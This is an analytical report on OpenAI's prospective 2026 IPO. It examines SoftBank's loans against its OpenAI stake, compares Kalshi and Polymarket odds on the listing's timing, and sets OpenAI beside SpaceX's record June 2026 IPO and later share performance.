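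To pay for its OpenAI shares in late 2025, SoftBank raised $10.1 billion by selling its entire holdings in Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom and part of its stake in T-Mobile US, according to IFR's *SoftBank levers up to raise OpenAI stake as new US$100bn round nears* (2026). It borrowed another $9.1 billion against shares in Arm and its Japanese mobile business. Over the whole financial year, SoftBank invested $44 billion and raised $49.6 billion from asset sales and bonds, on top of $15 billion in bridge loans, according to SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*.

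OpenAI was not a party to the loan, and SoftBank, with about 13% of the shares, could not force a listing. Even if SoftBank had badly needed an IPO by March 2027, that would have been only indirect evidence of what OpenAI would do.

### Borrowing against OpenAI shares

In April SoftBank sought a $10 billion margin loan, secured on its OpenAI shares. This was a more direct test than its previous loan of how banks valued those shares as collateral. The Next Web's *SoftBank wants to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI stake* reported that SoftBank was seeking a two-year loan, with an option to extend it by a year, at an interest rate of about 7.88%. At the March price, SoftBank's stake would be worth around $110 billion once it had paid all its instalments, so on paper the loan had ample security.

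Even so, several banks were unwilling to lend against shares in an unlisted company because they could not agree what the shares were worth. In May SoftBank reduced its request to as little as $6 billion, and then the talks stopped. They resumed around the start of July, again for $10 billion, after SoftBank offered to guarantee the loan itself. The guarantee would let the banks claim the difference from SoftBank if the OpenAI shares did not cover the debt.

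This is hard to reconcile with the idea that lenders were confident of an IPO within a year. A listing by early 2027 would have given the shares a market price halfway through a two-year loan, so banks that were sure of one would have seen the valuation problem as temporary. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Mizuho, which had led the bridge loan, were expected to take part in the revived margin loan, and SoftBank had to back that loan with its own credit too. The bridge loan had relied on SoftBank's credit from the start, which may be why SoftBank arranged it so much faster.

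The Next Web thought OpenAI's confidential filing in June had helped to revive the talks, since lenders could now see how the shares might get a market price. That may be partly right, but OpenAI had also said that going public might take a while, and the banks still got their guarantee.

Bloomberg reported on 6 August that the loan had closed, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake*. Outlook Business, an Indian business magazine, reported that some of the loan's terms could require SoftBank to provide more cash or repay early. Margin loans usually include such terms to protect the lender if the shares lose value.

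### How SoftBank set about repaying the bridge loan

By September SoftBank had drawn $30 billion of the $40 billion available, including $10 billion on 1 July to pay for its second instalment of OpenAI shares, and had repaid $4.1 billion. It then told its lenders that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September, according to SoftBank Group's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). That date was more than six months before the loan was due and earlier than almost anyone had expected OpenAI to list.

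The money for this came at least partly from new debt, as the Hong Kong banker had predicted. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a two-year loan of $11.87 billion that SoftBank arranged with around 20 banks in the second week of September, after first asking for $10 billion. This loan and the margin loan totalled $21.87 billion, about $4 billion less than SoftBank still owed on the bridge loan. SoftBank did not say what each loan would pay for, and both new loans could also have gone towards its final $10 billion instalment for OpenAI, due on 1 October.

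SoftBank raised more money after the repayment date. A filing on 24 September showed that it had issued $11.1 billion of bonds in dollars and euros, according to KSL's *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push* (2026), a Reuters report. Outlook Business had reported in August that SoftBank was considering a bond sale of $10 billion to $20 billion, which could help refinance the bridge loan.

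The refinancing gave SoftBank more time, so the company no longer needed an OpenAI listing by March 2027, if it ever had. It still had a great deal of debt. The $11.87 billion loan falls due in September 2028 if it runs its full two years, and the margin loan would fall due around August 2028 if SoftBank got the length it first asked for. A listing before then would make both easier to repay.

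## Prediction-market odds in spring 2026

In the second half of April 2026, prices on two prediction markets implied that the chance of an OpenAI IPO before 2027 was about 52% (Kalshi) or between 33% and 38% (Polymarket). Traders were thus less sure of a 2026 listing than the many press reports of a fourth-quarter date might suggest, though those reports seldom indicated how likely that date was. The odds did not rise well above 50% until around the end of May.

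### How a bet becomes a probability

Both companies run markets in event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2025), which introduced its IPO contract to the US derivatives regulator, limits prices to whole cents from 1 to 99. Each buyer of "Yes" is matched with a buyer of "No", and together they put up the $1 that the winner collects.

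Someone who thinks an IPO is 60% likely expects a Yes contract to pay 60 cents on average, and so expects to profit by buying one for less. Someone who thinks it is 40% likely expects to profit by buying No for less than 60 cents. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so people treat it as the traders' joint estimate.

Kalshi's price for an OpenAI IPO before 2027 was 52 cents around 20 April. With a hypothetical highest bid of 50 cents and lowest asking price of 54 cents, a trader would pay $54 for 100 Yes contracts. If the IPO happened in time, the trader would receive $100, a profit of $46. Otherwise, the trader would lose the $54. A trader who resold the contracts immediately would get only 50 cents each, losing $4 to the four-cent difference between the two quotes, called the bid-ask spread.

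The purchase also ties up the money for 255 days, until 31 December. At 4% a year, $54 would earn about $1.51 in a savings account over that time, so the bet is worthwhile only if the chance of an IPO is at least 55.5%. Buying 100 No contracts costs $50, which would earn about $1.40, so that bet is worthwhile only if the chance is 48.6% or less. Anyone whose estimate falls between 48.6% and 55.5% has no reason to trade, even before fees, so a price of 52% in such a market is compatible with any true estimate in that range of about seven points.

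Interest payments narrow that range. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, notes that Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. The interest depends on the contracts' current value, so a trader whose bet has lost value earns less than a saver would on the original stake.

### What each contract paid for

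Kalshi's contract depended on whether OpenAI would confirm an IPO by a certain date, and Polymarket's depended on whether OpenAI would sell shares to the public by then. The table compares the main clauses in Kalshi's full rules (*IPOEVENTCONFIRM*) and in the terms on Polymarket's page *OpenAI IPO by...?*.

| Clause | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Event that pays | Official confirmation of an IPO of common stock on a regulated exchange | First sale of stock by OpenAI to the public on a recognised stock exchange |
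| Deadline for a 2026 IPO | Before 1 January 2027 | By 31 December 2026 |
| Evidence | The SEC, then OpenAI, then the exchange, then eight named news organisations | "A consensus of credible reporting" |
| OpenAI files an S-1 and does nothing more | Does not pay | Does not pay, because OpenAI has sold no shares |
| OpenAI calls off the IPO after the SEC clears it | Pays | Does not pay |
| A listed company buys OpenAI | Does not count as an IPO | Settles at once as No |

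Kalshi's rules accept any one of three events as official confirmation:

- The SEC declares the S-1 effective, which is its final clearance for the sale.
- OpenAI publishes the final offer price and number of shares.
- An exchange assigns a ticker symbol and announces that it has approved the company for listing through an IPO.

The rules use the date of the confirmation, even if trading begins later. Filing an S-1 is not enough, and neither is a press report unless OpenAI, its banks, the exchange or a regulator confirms it. The rules also exclude a direct listing in which the company sells no new shares, a merger with a listed shell company, and a listing of preferred shares alone.

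"Confirm" therefore has a narrower meaning in Kalshi's contract than in ordinary speech. If Altman had announced in May that OpenAI would list in November, the contract would not have paid out until one of the three events took place.

In *Prediction-Market Pricing of the 2026 Mega-IPOs*, an analysis for the data company Dune, Armani (2026) points out that in a normal IPO those events come only one or two business days before the first trade. Almost any IPO that paid on Polymarket would already have paid on Kalshi, so Kalshi's price should have been only slightly higher.

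### The odds from April to the start of June

| Date in 2026 | Deadline for the IPO | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 April | 30 June | – | 3% |
| About 16 April | 31 December | – | 35% |
| Second half of April | 31 December | about 52% | 33–38% |
| About 14 May | 30 June | – | 2% |
| About 14 May | 31 December | – | 27% |
| About 20 May | 31 December | – | 32% |
| 2 June | 30 September | 59% | 39% |
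| 2 June | 31 December | 86% | 71% |

The mid-April and mid-May prices come from copies of Polymarket's page *OpenAI IPO by...?* on unofficial mirror sites. The price for about 20 May comes from Value The Markets' *Polymarket Launches IPO Prediction Hub for Traders*, and the 2 June prices come from Armani. The series starts two weeks after the $122 billion March round closed, so it does not show how traders reacted to the round.

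Polymarket's price for a 2026 IPO drifted down by about eight percentage points between mid-April and mid-May. A late-April report that OpenAI had missed internal targets for sales and users may partly explain the decline. *SoftBank and Oracle Shares Fall Amidst Doubts Over OpenAI IPO Plans* (Miller, 2026) said on 28 April that the missed targets had left OpenAI with only a 15% chance on Polymarket of listing before 2027. But the contract for that deadline stood at 33% the next day, little lower than two weeks before, so the 15% figure may have come from a different contract.

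News outlets' explanations for the odds also need checking. Value The Markets took the 32% price as a sign of doubt about when OpenAI would restructure into a company that could list, but OpenAI had completed its restructuring the previous October. People bet for different reasons, which can't be determined from the price alone.

Between about 20 May and 2 June, the Polymarket price rose from 32% to 71%. On 20 May the press reported that OpenAI was about to file a confidential S-1, and on 1 June Anthropic announced a confidential filing of its own. A filing would not have settled either contract, but it would have made a listing within seven months feasible. Armani links the May reports to a fall in the odds later in June. The reports fit the earlier rise better, and Armani's figures for OpenAI begin after that rise.

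Subtracting the September figure from the December one in the 2 June prices gives a 27% chance on Kalshi and a 32% chance on Polymarket of an IPO in the fourth quarter. Kalshi's traders now thought OpenAI was about twice as likely to confirm an IPO by the end of September as in the fourth quarter, which the press had been naming since January.

### Bets on Anthropic and on OpenAI's value

Polymarket users could also bet on whether Anthropic or OpenAI would list first. Around mid-May, Anthropic stood at 68%, according to a copy of the page *Will Anthropic or OpenAI IPO first?*, with $54,491 traded. The contract was to pay both sides 50 cents if neither company listed by the end of 2027, so the price can't be read directly as the probability that Anthropic would list first.

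If traders saw a 20% chance that neither company would list in time, that would add 10 cents to the price of each side. A price of 68 cents for Anthropic would then mean a 58% chance that it listed first and a 22% chance that OpenAI did. Kalshi ran a similar market, but under its *IPOCONFIRMFIRST* terms, a bet on either company would lose if neither confirmed an IPO in time, so the same beliefs would have produced a price of 58 cents. Kalshi's price for Anthropic was 76 cents on 8 June, Benzinga reported, after Anthropic had announced its filing.

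Bets on what OpenAI would be worth at the end of its first day of trading drew more money than bets on the date. By about mid-May, traders had put $1.46 million into seven such contracts, according to PolymarketScan's *OpenAI IPO Closing Market Cap*. That was about three times the total for the 31 December date contract. The contract for a value between $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion stood at 4.5%.

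That low price mostly reflected doubt that OpenAI would list by the market's deadline. One of the seven contracts paid if OpenAI did not list by then, and a bet on any range of values could win only if it did. Polymarket's odds of an IPO by the end of 2026 were 27%. If that was the deadline, the chance of a value in that range given a listing was 4.5 ÷ 27, or about 17%.

Kalshi offered no bets on valuations. The Information explained on 27 May that a contract directly tied to a security could involve the SEC, and quoted a lawyer as saying that only national securities exchanges could offer such contracts to ordinary US investors. Polymarket offered its bets on private companies only outside the United States, and Axios doubted in *Polymarket expands into private share bets (sort of)* (2026) that the newest of these bets would ever reach Americans.

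The newest contracts, launched in May, included one on whether OpenAI would pass $1 trillion at an IPO before 2027, according to Unchained. Others were on private valuations, based on Nasdaq Private Market's records of private share sales. The Information reported odds of 20% that OpenAI would reach a $1 trillion private valuation by the end of June, and 93% that Anthropic would. The private-valuation contracts could pay out without a listing, so they are evidence about demand for OpenAI's shares but little evidence about the date of an IPO.

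### Why Kalshi and Polymarket disagreed

The two venues' odds differed by 14 to 19 percentage points in the second half of April. On 2 June they were still 15 points apart for the December deadline and 20 apart for September. The difference in wording alone is unlikely to explain the April gap. Traders would have had to see at least a 14% chance that OpenAI would confirm an IPO by 31 December but not start trading by then, and companies rarely list in the last days of December or withdraw once the SEC has cleared the sale. The venues' odds on SpaceX, with the same difference in wording, stayed within a point or two of each other.

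In April, someone with access to both markets could have tried to profit from this gap by buying No on Kalshi for about 48 cents and Yes on Polymarket for about 38 cents, a total of 86 cents. One of the two contracts would pay $1 unless OpenAI confirmed an IPO before the deadline but began trading after it. That payout would give a profit of 14 cents, or 16% in about eight months. If enough people made these trades, the two prices would move closer together.

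In practice, few people could profit from the price difference between Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi catered to Americans, who could not trade Polymarket's contracts, and Armani describes the two groups of users as separate, with no arbitrage between them. Spreads and fees on both platforms would also have reduced the profit. Even in the 2024 US presidential election, when bettors traded $3.3 billion on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi, the prices did not fully converge. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) attributes this to differences in the contracts' terms, separate groups of users and the difficulty of trading across platforms.

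Some Kalshi users may also have misunderstood the contract. The Information described Kalshi's bets as being about the month in which companies would "announce" an IPO, and traders who thought an announcement would be enough would have paid more for Yes. This is a guess, but it would help explain why Kalshi's price for OpenAI was higher on every date for which both markets' prices are known.

The two prices were 14 points apart for nearly the same event, so whatever the cause, at least one of them must have been about seven points or more from the true probability.

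### How little money moved the price

The price of Polymarket's 31 December contract fell from 35% to 27% between about 16 April and 14 May. Total trading volume since the contract opened rose from $426,226 to $453,363 over those four weeks, an increase of less than $1,000 a day, so a handful of people could have caused the whole drop.

Related contracts were even more thinly traded. *Will OpenAI not IPO by December 31, 2026?*, a page on the prediction-market tracker Orrery, showed $119 traded in the previous 24 hours and only $5,400 of visible orders in a snapshot that appears to date from late April. Orrery warned that small orders could move the price.

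Trading picked up after the reports of 20 May. About a day later, Orrery's *OpenAI IPO by...?* showed $277,000 traded in 24 hours across Polymarket's date contracts. The 31 December contract accounted for $60,000 of this, more than twice what it had traded in the four weeks to mid-May. The rise in the odds at the end of May therefore involved much more money than the earlier drift, and deserves more weight. The sums were still far smaller than what banks and private investors had at stake in an OpenAI listing.

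Research is mixed on whether thin trading makes prices less accurate. Two recent papers measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

*OpenMarket* (2026) examined short-dated Polymarket contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would go up or down. Forecasts were less accurate when a wider bid-ask spread made trading more expensive, scoring about 0.185, compared with about 0.162 when the spread was at its one-cent minimum (lower scores are better). *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) compared 1,019 settled markets on many subjects and found that errors were smaller in markets with wider spreads. The paper suggests that these markets are different in kind, smaller and more specialised, and does not conclude that wide spreads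 improve accuracy.

The Bitcoin result is the better guide to the effect of thin trading, because it comes from comparing similar contracts. But those contracts settle quickly and depend on a price that everyone can see. An IPO depends on decisions that OpenAI's directors and bankers make in private, and more trading would make the odds more accurate only if some traders knew something about those decisions.

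### Prices for distant events

Forgone interest can also distort the price of a contract that may not settle for eight months. At Polymarket's mid-May price, a bet on an IPO tied up 27 cents and a bet against it tied up 73 cents. At 4% a year until 31 December, the forgone interest would be about 0.7 cents on the first bet and 1.8 cents on the second. Someone who thought the true chance was 26% would expect to make only 1 cent by betting against an IPO, less than the forgone interest, so a price that was slightly too high could persist. Prices tend to be too low for events with a chance above 50%, because betting on them ties up more money than betting against them, so the overall effect is to pull prices towards 50%.

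Estimates of the size of this effect vary widely. Maresca cites a 2013 study by Page and Clemen that found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for distant events, based on more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier prediction market. In real markets, it is hard to separate the cost of waiting from the lack of information about the distant future. Maresca therefore simulated markets with language models as traders, gave them the same information whether the event was four days or two years away, and compared the resulting prices with a probability that was known in advance.

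The longer wait added only 0.72 points of bias. Paying interest on open positions removed about 83% of the effect on accuracy and raised the share of wealth that simulated traders put into the market from 17% to 62%. Simulated traders may behave more rationally than people, so the real bias could be larger. The OpenAI contracts also ran for well under two years. Maresca's result suggests the cost of waiting was a smaller problem for these contracts than the gap between the venues.

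The largest body of evidence comes from Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le tested whether prices were calibrated, meaning for example that contracts priced at 70 cents paid out 70% of the time. For each subject and length of time to settlement, Le fitted this equation:

logit(true probability) = a + b × logit(price), where logit(x) = log(x ÷ (1 − x))

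If a is 0 and b is 1, prices can be read directly as probabilities. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 for trades in the last hour before settlement and 1.32 for trades more than a month before it. For those earlier trades, b was 1.20 for finance contracts and 1.73 for political ones.

Applying the finance figure to OpenAI, with a set to 0, would lower Polymarket's 27% in mid-May to 23% and raise its 71% on 2 June to 75%. Kalshi's 52% in April would hardly change, so the correction would slightly widen the gap between the venues. But Le's finance category is mostly bets on share indices, interest rates and economic figures. A few people decide when a company lists, so the question has something in common with politics too, and the political figure would turn 27% into 15% and 71% into 82%. Neither correction is safe to apply mechanically to a single contract,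 particularly as Le estimates that about half of the variation in b is noise.

### The case for using the odds

In Le's data, the typical finance contract on Kalshi had only 38 trades, yet the average gap between price and actual frequency across all finance contracts was 1.6 percentage points. Prices can therefore be useful even when trading is light, though calibration over thousands of contracts doesn't prove that any one price is right.

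Polymarket's prices for an OpenAI IPO were consistent across two contracts, although the contracts had separate buyers and sellers. The one in Orrery's late-April snapshot, which paid if OpenAI did not list in 2026, cost 65 cents. That implies a 35% chance of an IPO, which was within the range of the main contract's prices at the time.

The odds also had to be more precise than the press reports. A contract has a deadline and written rules, so its price can be compared with the outcome, while a report that OpenAI "could" list by the fourth quarter is compatible with almost any probability. Taken as the ends of a range, the two venues' April odds put the chance of an IPO in 2026 between a third and a half. That range is wide, but it excludes the near-certainty that a reader might have inferred from the headlines.

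Armani also argues that the prices come from outsiders, not from the company or its underwriters, who have an interest in making a listing look likely. But the prices were only partly independent, because traders learned about OpenAI's plans mainly from press reports, and those reports relied on unnamed people who may have had that interest. A rise in the odds after a report showed how seriously traders took the report, but did not independently confirm it.

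## The comparison with SpaceX's record IPO

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, listed on 12 June 2026 in the largest IPO ever. Its plans were already fairly definite in March, and journalists often mentioned them alongside OpenAI's. *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026) described SpaceX as potentially the first of three "mega-IPOs", followed by OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX had become partly an AI company in February by taking over xAI, the Musk company that makes the Grok models. Its IPO is good evidence of how fast a very large company can list and how much money investors will provide, but weaker evidence of what they would pay for OpenAI.

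### The plan in March and the record it would break

By 26 March, SpaceX hoped to raise as much as $75 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.75 trillion, according to *SpaceX targets $1.75 trillion valuation in landmark planned IPO* (Tolomia, 2026), which drew on reports by Bloomberg and the Financial Times. Executives had just increased the fundraising target from $50 billion. They planned to sell less than 5% of the company, possibly in June, and had already chosen five banks.

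Saudi Aramco had held the record since December 2019, when its IPO raised $25.6 billion. The total rose to $29.4 billion after the underwriters bought extra shares under an over-allotment option, which lets them buy up to 15% more shares at the offer price. SpaceX's target was about two and a half times that total. The biggest IPO in the United States had been Alibaba's, which raised $21.8 billion for the Chinese online retailer in 2014, according to Gioino (2026), in *Live updates from SpaceX IPO debut*.

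OpenAI raised $122 billion in its private round, more than any company had ever raised by listing. The round was more than four times the size of Aramco's IPO and 1.6 times SpaceX's target. But OpenAI raised more than SpaceX sought partly because it sold a much larger share of itself, 14.3% at the post-money valuation, while SpaceX planned to sell about 4.2%. Selling 4.2% of OpenAI at $852 billion would have raised about $36 billion.

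The buyers were also different. OpenAI raised $12 billion of its round from financial institutions and individuals, the part most like the proceeds of an IPO, and that was about a sixth of what SpaceX sought from the stock market. SpaceX reserved roughly 30% of its offering, or about $22.5 billion of shares, for small investors, while OpenAI had raised about $3 billion from individuals.

A company also receives the money from an IPO all at once. SpaceX received all of its proceeds on 15 June, one business day after trading began, whereas OpenAI had collected only about $47 billion of its funding round by the start of April.

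### How SpaceX reached the market in 72 days

The table shows the main steps, with the odds that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave at the time for a SpaceX IPO by 30 June. The odds come from Armani.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since filing | Odds of a listing by 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Confidential draft S-1 | 0 | 72–74% |
| 15 May | Press report of a faster timetable | 44 | Above 90% |
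| 20 May | Public S-1 | 49 | About 97% |
| 4 June | Start of the roadshow | 64 | 99% on Kalshi |
| 11 June | Final price | 71 | – |
| 12 June | First trade | 72 | – |

While its filing was confidential, SpaceX revised the draft and prepared to brief large investors privately. US rules allow such "testing-the-waters" meetings before a company publishes its S-1. The roadshow, the round of formal presentations to investors, could not begin until 15 days after the S-1 became public. SpaceX started it on the fifteenth day, a week earlier than expected, because the SEC had finished its review ahead of schedule.

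SpaceX named a single price before its roadshow, whereas most companies wait for investors' orders before setting one. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 3 June, offers 555,555,555 shares at an expected $135 each, a total of $75 billion. Investors ordered more than $250 billion of shares at that price, Gioino reported, so many received only part of their order.

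At SpaceX's speed, a company could file confidentially in late July and list on 1 October, or file in early October and list in mid-December. OpenAI's not having filed by the end of March was therefore no evidence against the reports that it would list in the fourth quarter. It filed in June, and at the same speed it could have listed before the end of August.

SpaceX was unusually fast, and OpenAI could not count on matching it, partly because the SEC might have asked more questions about OpenAI's unusual structure and its large contracts with its own shareholders. A company can also file long before it intends to sell shares, so the 72 days indicate only how soon OpenAI could list.

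### How the betting markets did

Traders correctly expected SpaceX to list in June. On 1 April they already put the probability at nearly 75%, and the company's confidential filing that day did not change the odds. Traders had presumably expected the filing, because the press had already reported the target month, the amount to be raised and the banks. The odds rose from the high 70s to above 90% only on 15 May, when a report gave dates for the roadshow and pricing.

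One correct forecast is little evidence that the odds were well calibrated. A 73% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.073, much better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But a trader who had believed every press report would have scored even better.

The comparison does help explain why traders were less sure about OpenAI. In the second half of April they gave OpenAI a 33% to 52% chance of listing by the end of the year, though it had six months longer than SpaceX. Press reports named a quarter for OpenAI's listing and two law firms, but SpaceX had a planned month, a fundraising target and a group of banks. The odds on both companies rose as their preparations became more specific.

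### What SpaceX raised and how its shares traded

The underwriters used their whole over-allotment option, so SpaceX sold 638,888,888 shares, or about 4.9% of the company. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) puts the proceeds at about $85.7 billion. At $135 a share, the company was worth $1.77 trillion.

The shares opened at just above $150 and closed at $160.95, 19% above the offer price, according to Michigan Public (2026). The closing price valued the company at about $2.1 trillion. IPO buyers had gained $25.95 a share, or $16.6 billion in total. A higher offer price would have brought some of that money to SpaceX, so the first-day rise was also a cost to its existing shareholders. If OpenAI sold $60 billion of shares and they rose by the same percentage, the buyers would gain about $11.5 billion on the first day.

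| Date in 2026 | Share price | Change from $135 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, first close | $160.95 | +19% |
| 18 June, end of first week | about $185 | +37% |
| Peak | above $225 | more than +67% |
| 15 July | $134 | −1% |
| 28 October | $145.23 | +8% |
| 27 November | $127.44 | −6% |
| 4 December, during trading | $131.29 | −3% |

SpaceX ended its first week of trading as the world's sixth-largest listed company, worth $2.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Shares End First Week of Trading Up 37% From IPO Price* (2026). The shares peaked above $225 and then slid, according to Brown's *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO, spiked above $225* (2026). By 15 July they had fallen below the $135 IPO price for the first time. The Straits Times' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (2026) attributed the fall to profit-taking and to worries about the high valuation,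 possible interest-rate rises and SpaceX's debt. The company had just raised $25 billion by selling bonds.

SpaceX's share price had recovered by late October but fell 12% over the next 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). Since then, a possible merger with Tesla has made the price harder to interpret. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, its chair said the companies were negotiating but had not reached an agreement. After the meeting, 胡 (2026) valued SpaceX at $1.88 trillion in *特斯拉股东大会上，马斯克只字未提与SpaceX合并事宜*, written for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. SpaceX's shares fell more than 5% the next day, according to 金融界's Chinese market report *美股异动* (2026).

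People who bought at the offer price and held until December had lost about 3%, and those who bought at the first day's close had lost 18%. Such losses are common after very large IPOs. Gioino estimated that one of the largest offerings would have a roughly 50% chance of losing money over its first three months. Facebook lost nearly half its value in the three months after its 2012 IPO and took more than a year to return to its offer price, but later became one of the most successful very large IPOs.

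SpaceX kept the $85.7 billion it raised whatever happened to its share price, which is encouraging for a company that wants to raise a large sum once. OpenAI, however, expected to need more money for years. If its share price were low after an IPO, each later sale of shares would dilute existing owners more. Some reports linked SpaceX's trading to OpenAI's decision to wait.

### How alike the two companies were

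OpenAI compares better with SpaceX on revenue than one might expect from their valuations. The OpenAI figures below come from *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for PitchBook, which sells data on private companies. The SpaceX revenue and loss figures come from Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) and include xAI.

| | SpaceX | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $18.7 billion | about $13.1 billion |
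| Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 | $4.69 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Loss in the first quarter of 2026 | $4.27 billion (net) | about $7 billion (adjusted operating loss) |
| Valuation | $1.77 trillion (IPO) | $852 billion (March round) |
| Valuation divided by 2025 revenue | 95 | 65 |
| Valuation divided by run-rate revenue | 94 | 37 |

Run-rate revenue here is the first quarter's revenue multiplied by four. By that measure, OpenAI was growing quickly and SpaceX was hardly growing, although Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's revenue had risen about 33% in 2025. At 94 times its run-rate revenue, OpenAI would have been worth more than $2 trillion.

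They had good reasons not to. SpaceX dominates the launch market, and its satellite internet business, Starlink, is highly profitable. Rolfes puts Starlink's margin at 63% before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. OpenAI had no such business to pay for its AI models. In the first quarter, SpaceX lost 91 cents for each dollar of revenue, while OpenAI lost about $1.22. These figures are only roughly comparable because a net loss includes items that an adjusted operating loss leaves out.

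Many investors also thought $135 a share was too much for SpaceX. The research firm Morningstar, which owns PitchBook, valued the company at $780 billion, less than half the IPO valuation, and thought small investors could probably buy shares for less later. The shares were cheaper by July, but still far above Morningstar's estimate. The IPO showed that enough buyers would pay 94 times revenue for SpaceX in June, but that does not make the multiple a sound basis for pricing OpenAI.

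The merger with xAI makes SpaceX look more like OpenAI than it is. The deal valued xAI, including the social network X, at $250 billion, about a fifth of the combined company's $1.25 trillion. Lipschultz and Ludlow cited an estimate that SpaceX would have revenue of nearly $20 billion in 2026, with less than $1 billion coming from xAI. xAI accounted for a much larger share of the company's spending, at around $1 billion a month according to Tolomia. Investors could not buy xAI separately, so SpaceX's share price does not show how they valued an AI developer.

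SpaceX also depended on the AI industry as a supplier of computing power. Axios reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month. Over a full year that would be $15 billion, equal to 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. A fall in AI spending would therefore hurt SpaceX too, both as a supplier to one AI developer and as the owner of another.

Ordinary shareholders would not control the board of either company. Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after SpaceX's IPO, according to its S-1, mostly through Class B shares that carry ten votes each. Pension officials put his ownership at about 42% of the company in a letter that Gioino cited, and pointed out that nobody could remove him without his own vote.

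The large number of orders for SpaceX shares suggests that many investors will buy into a company they cannot control. But Musk has a strong reason to care about SpaceX's share price because his wealth depends on it. OpenAI's board answers to a nonprofit that must put its mission first, and Altman has no disclosed shareholding. Investors who trusted Musk to make them money might not accept OpenAI's arrangement at a similar price.

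### Whether the market could absorb three giant listings

Some analysts worried that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would together try to raise more money than the stock market could easily provide. Rolfes estimated that if all three listed in the fourth quarter of 2026 and each sold 5% to 10% of its shares, they would raise between $180 billion and $365 billion. All US IPOs in 2021, a record year, had together raised about $155 billion. The calculation below uses SpaceX's IPO valuation and the latest private valuations of the other two, and comes close to Rolfes's range.

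| Company | Valuation | Selling 5% | Selling 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $1,770 billion | $89 billion | $177 billion |
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $48 billion | $97 billion |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $43 billion | $85 billion |
| Total | $3,587 billion | $179 billion | $359 billion |

The assumption about timing was already doubtful when PitchBook published the estimate on 2 June, because Axios had reported in May that SpaceX expected to start trading in late June. SpaceX started trading on 12 June. Without SpaceX, the range for the fourth quarter falls to between $91 billion and $182 billion. If Anthropic and OpenAI each sold 4.9% of their shares, as SpaceX did, they would raise about $88 billion between them, hardly more than SpaceX raised alone.

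The comparison with 2021 also makes the sums look more alarming than they are. Total IPO proceeds depend on how many companies want to sell shares as well as how much investors can spend. US-listed companies are together worth well over $50 trillion, so even $365 billion is less than 1% of the value of the shares investors already own. Private investors had also committed $187 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic in their latest rounds alone, more than the lower end of Rolfes's estimate, though some of that money came from suppliers and was due in instalments.

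SpaceX's order book is further evidence that the money existed. Investors ordered at least $160 billion more of its shares than they received, nearly twice what the other two companies would need if they each sold 4.9%. The orders overstated real demand, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of their order tend to ask for more than they want. Some investors also wanted SpaceX shares in particular and might not have moved the money to an AI company.

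The worry is more convincing when applied to share prices. Rolfes expected pension funds and other large investors to pay for the new shares by selling some of their holdings in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Those sales could lower technology share prices generally, including the price investors would pay for OpenAI. The last company to list would be affected most, so the argument favours listing early even if the market has enough money for all three.

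Estimates of IPO proceeds also leave out the shares that employees and earlier investors can sell later. SpaceX released these from lock-up in stages instead of all at once after six months. On 6 August, more than 900 million shares became available to sell (Towfighi, 2026, *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today. Here's what to know*). At $135 each they were worth over $120 billion, more than the whole IPO, although many holders would not have wanted to sell. The price was above $135 again in late October, so the market seems to have absorbed this supply without lasting damage. The last locked-up shares were due for release on 8 December (Carter, 2026, *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date*).

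### How much index funds would have to buy

Index funds hold shares in every company in an index, roughly in proportion to its weight, so they must buy a new member's shares whatever the price. Under a rule that took effect in May 2026, a very large company can join the Nasdaq-100, an index of big companies on the Nasdaq exchange, as few as 15 trading days after listing instead of about three months. Gioino reported that FTSE Russell and other index providers had also agreed to admit SpaceX quickly.

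The amount these funds must buy depends on how an index treats shares that are not for sale. Suppose funds tracking a group of indices own 10% of the tradable shares of every member. If the indices count only SpaceX's free float, initially about $86 billion at the offer price, the funds need to buy $8.6 billion. If the indices count the whole company, the funds need to buy $177 billion, about twice the free float. Most large indices therefore use the free float, although providers have different rules for companies that float only a small part of their shares.

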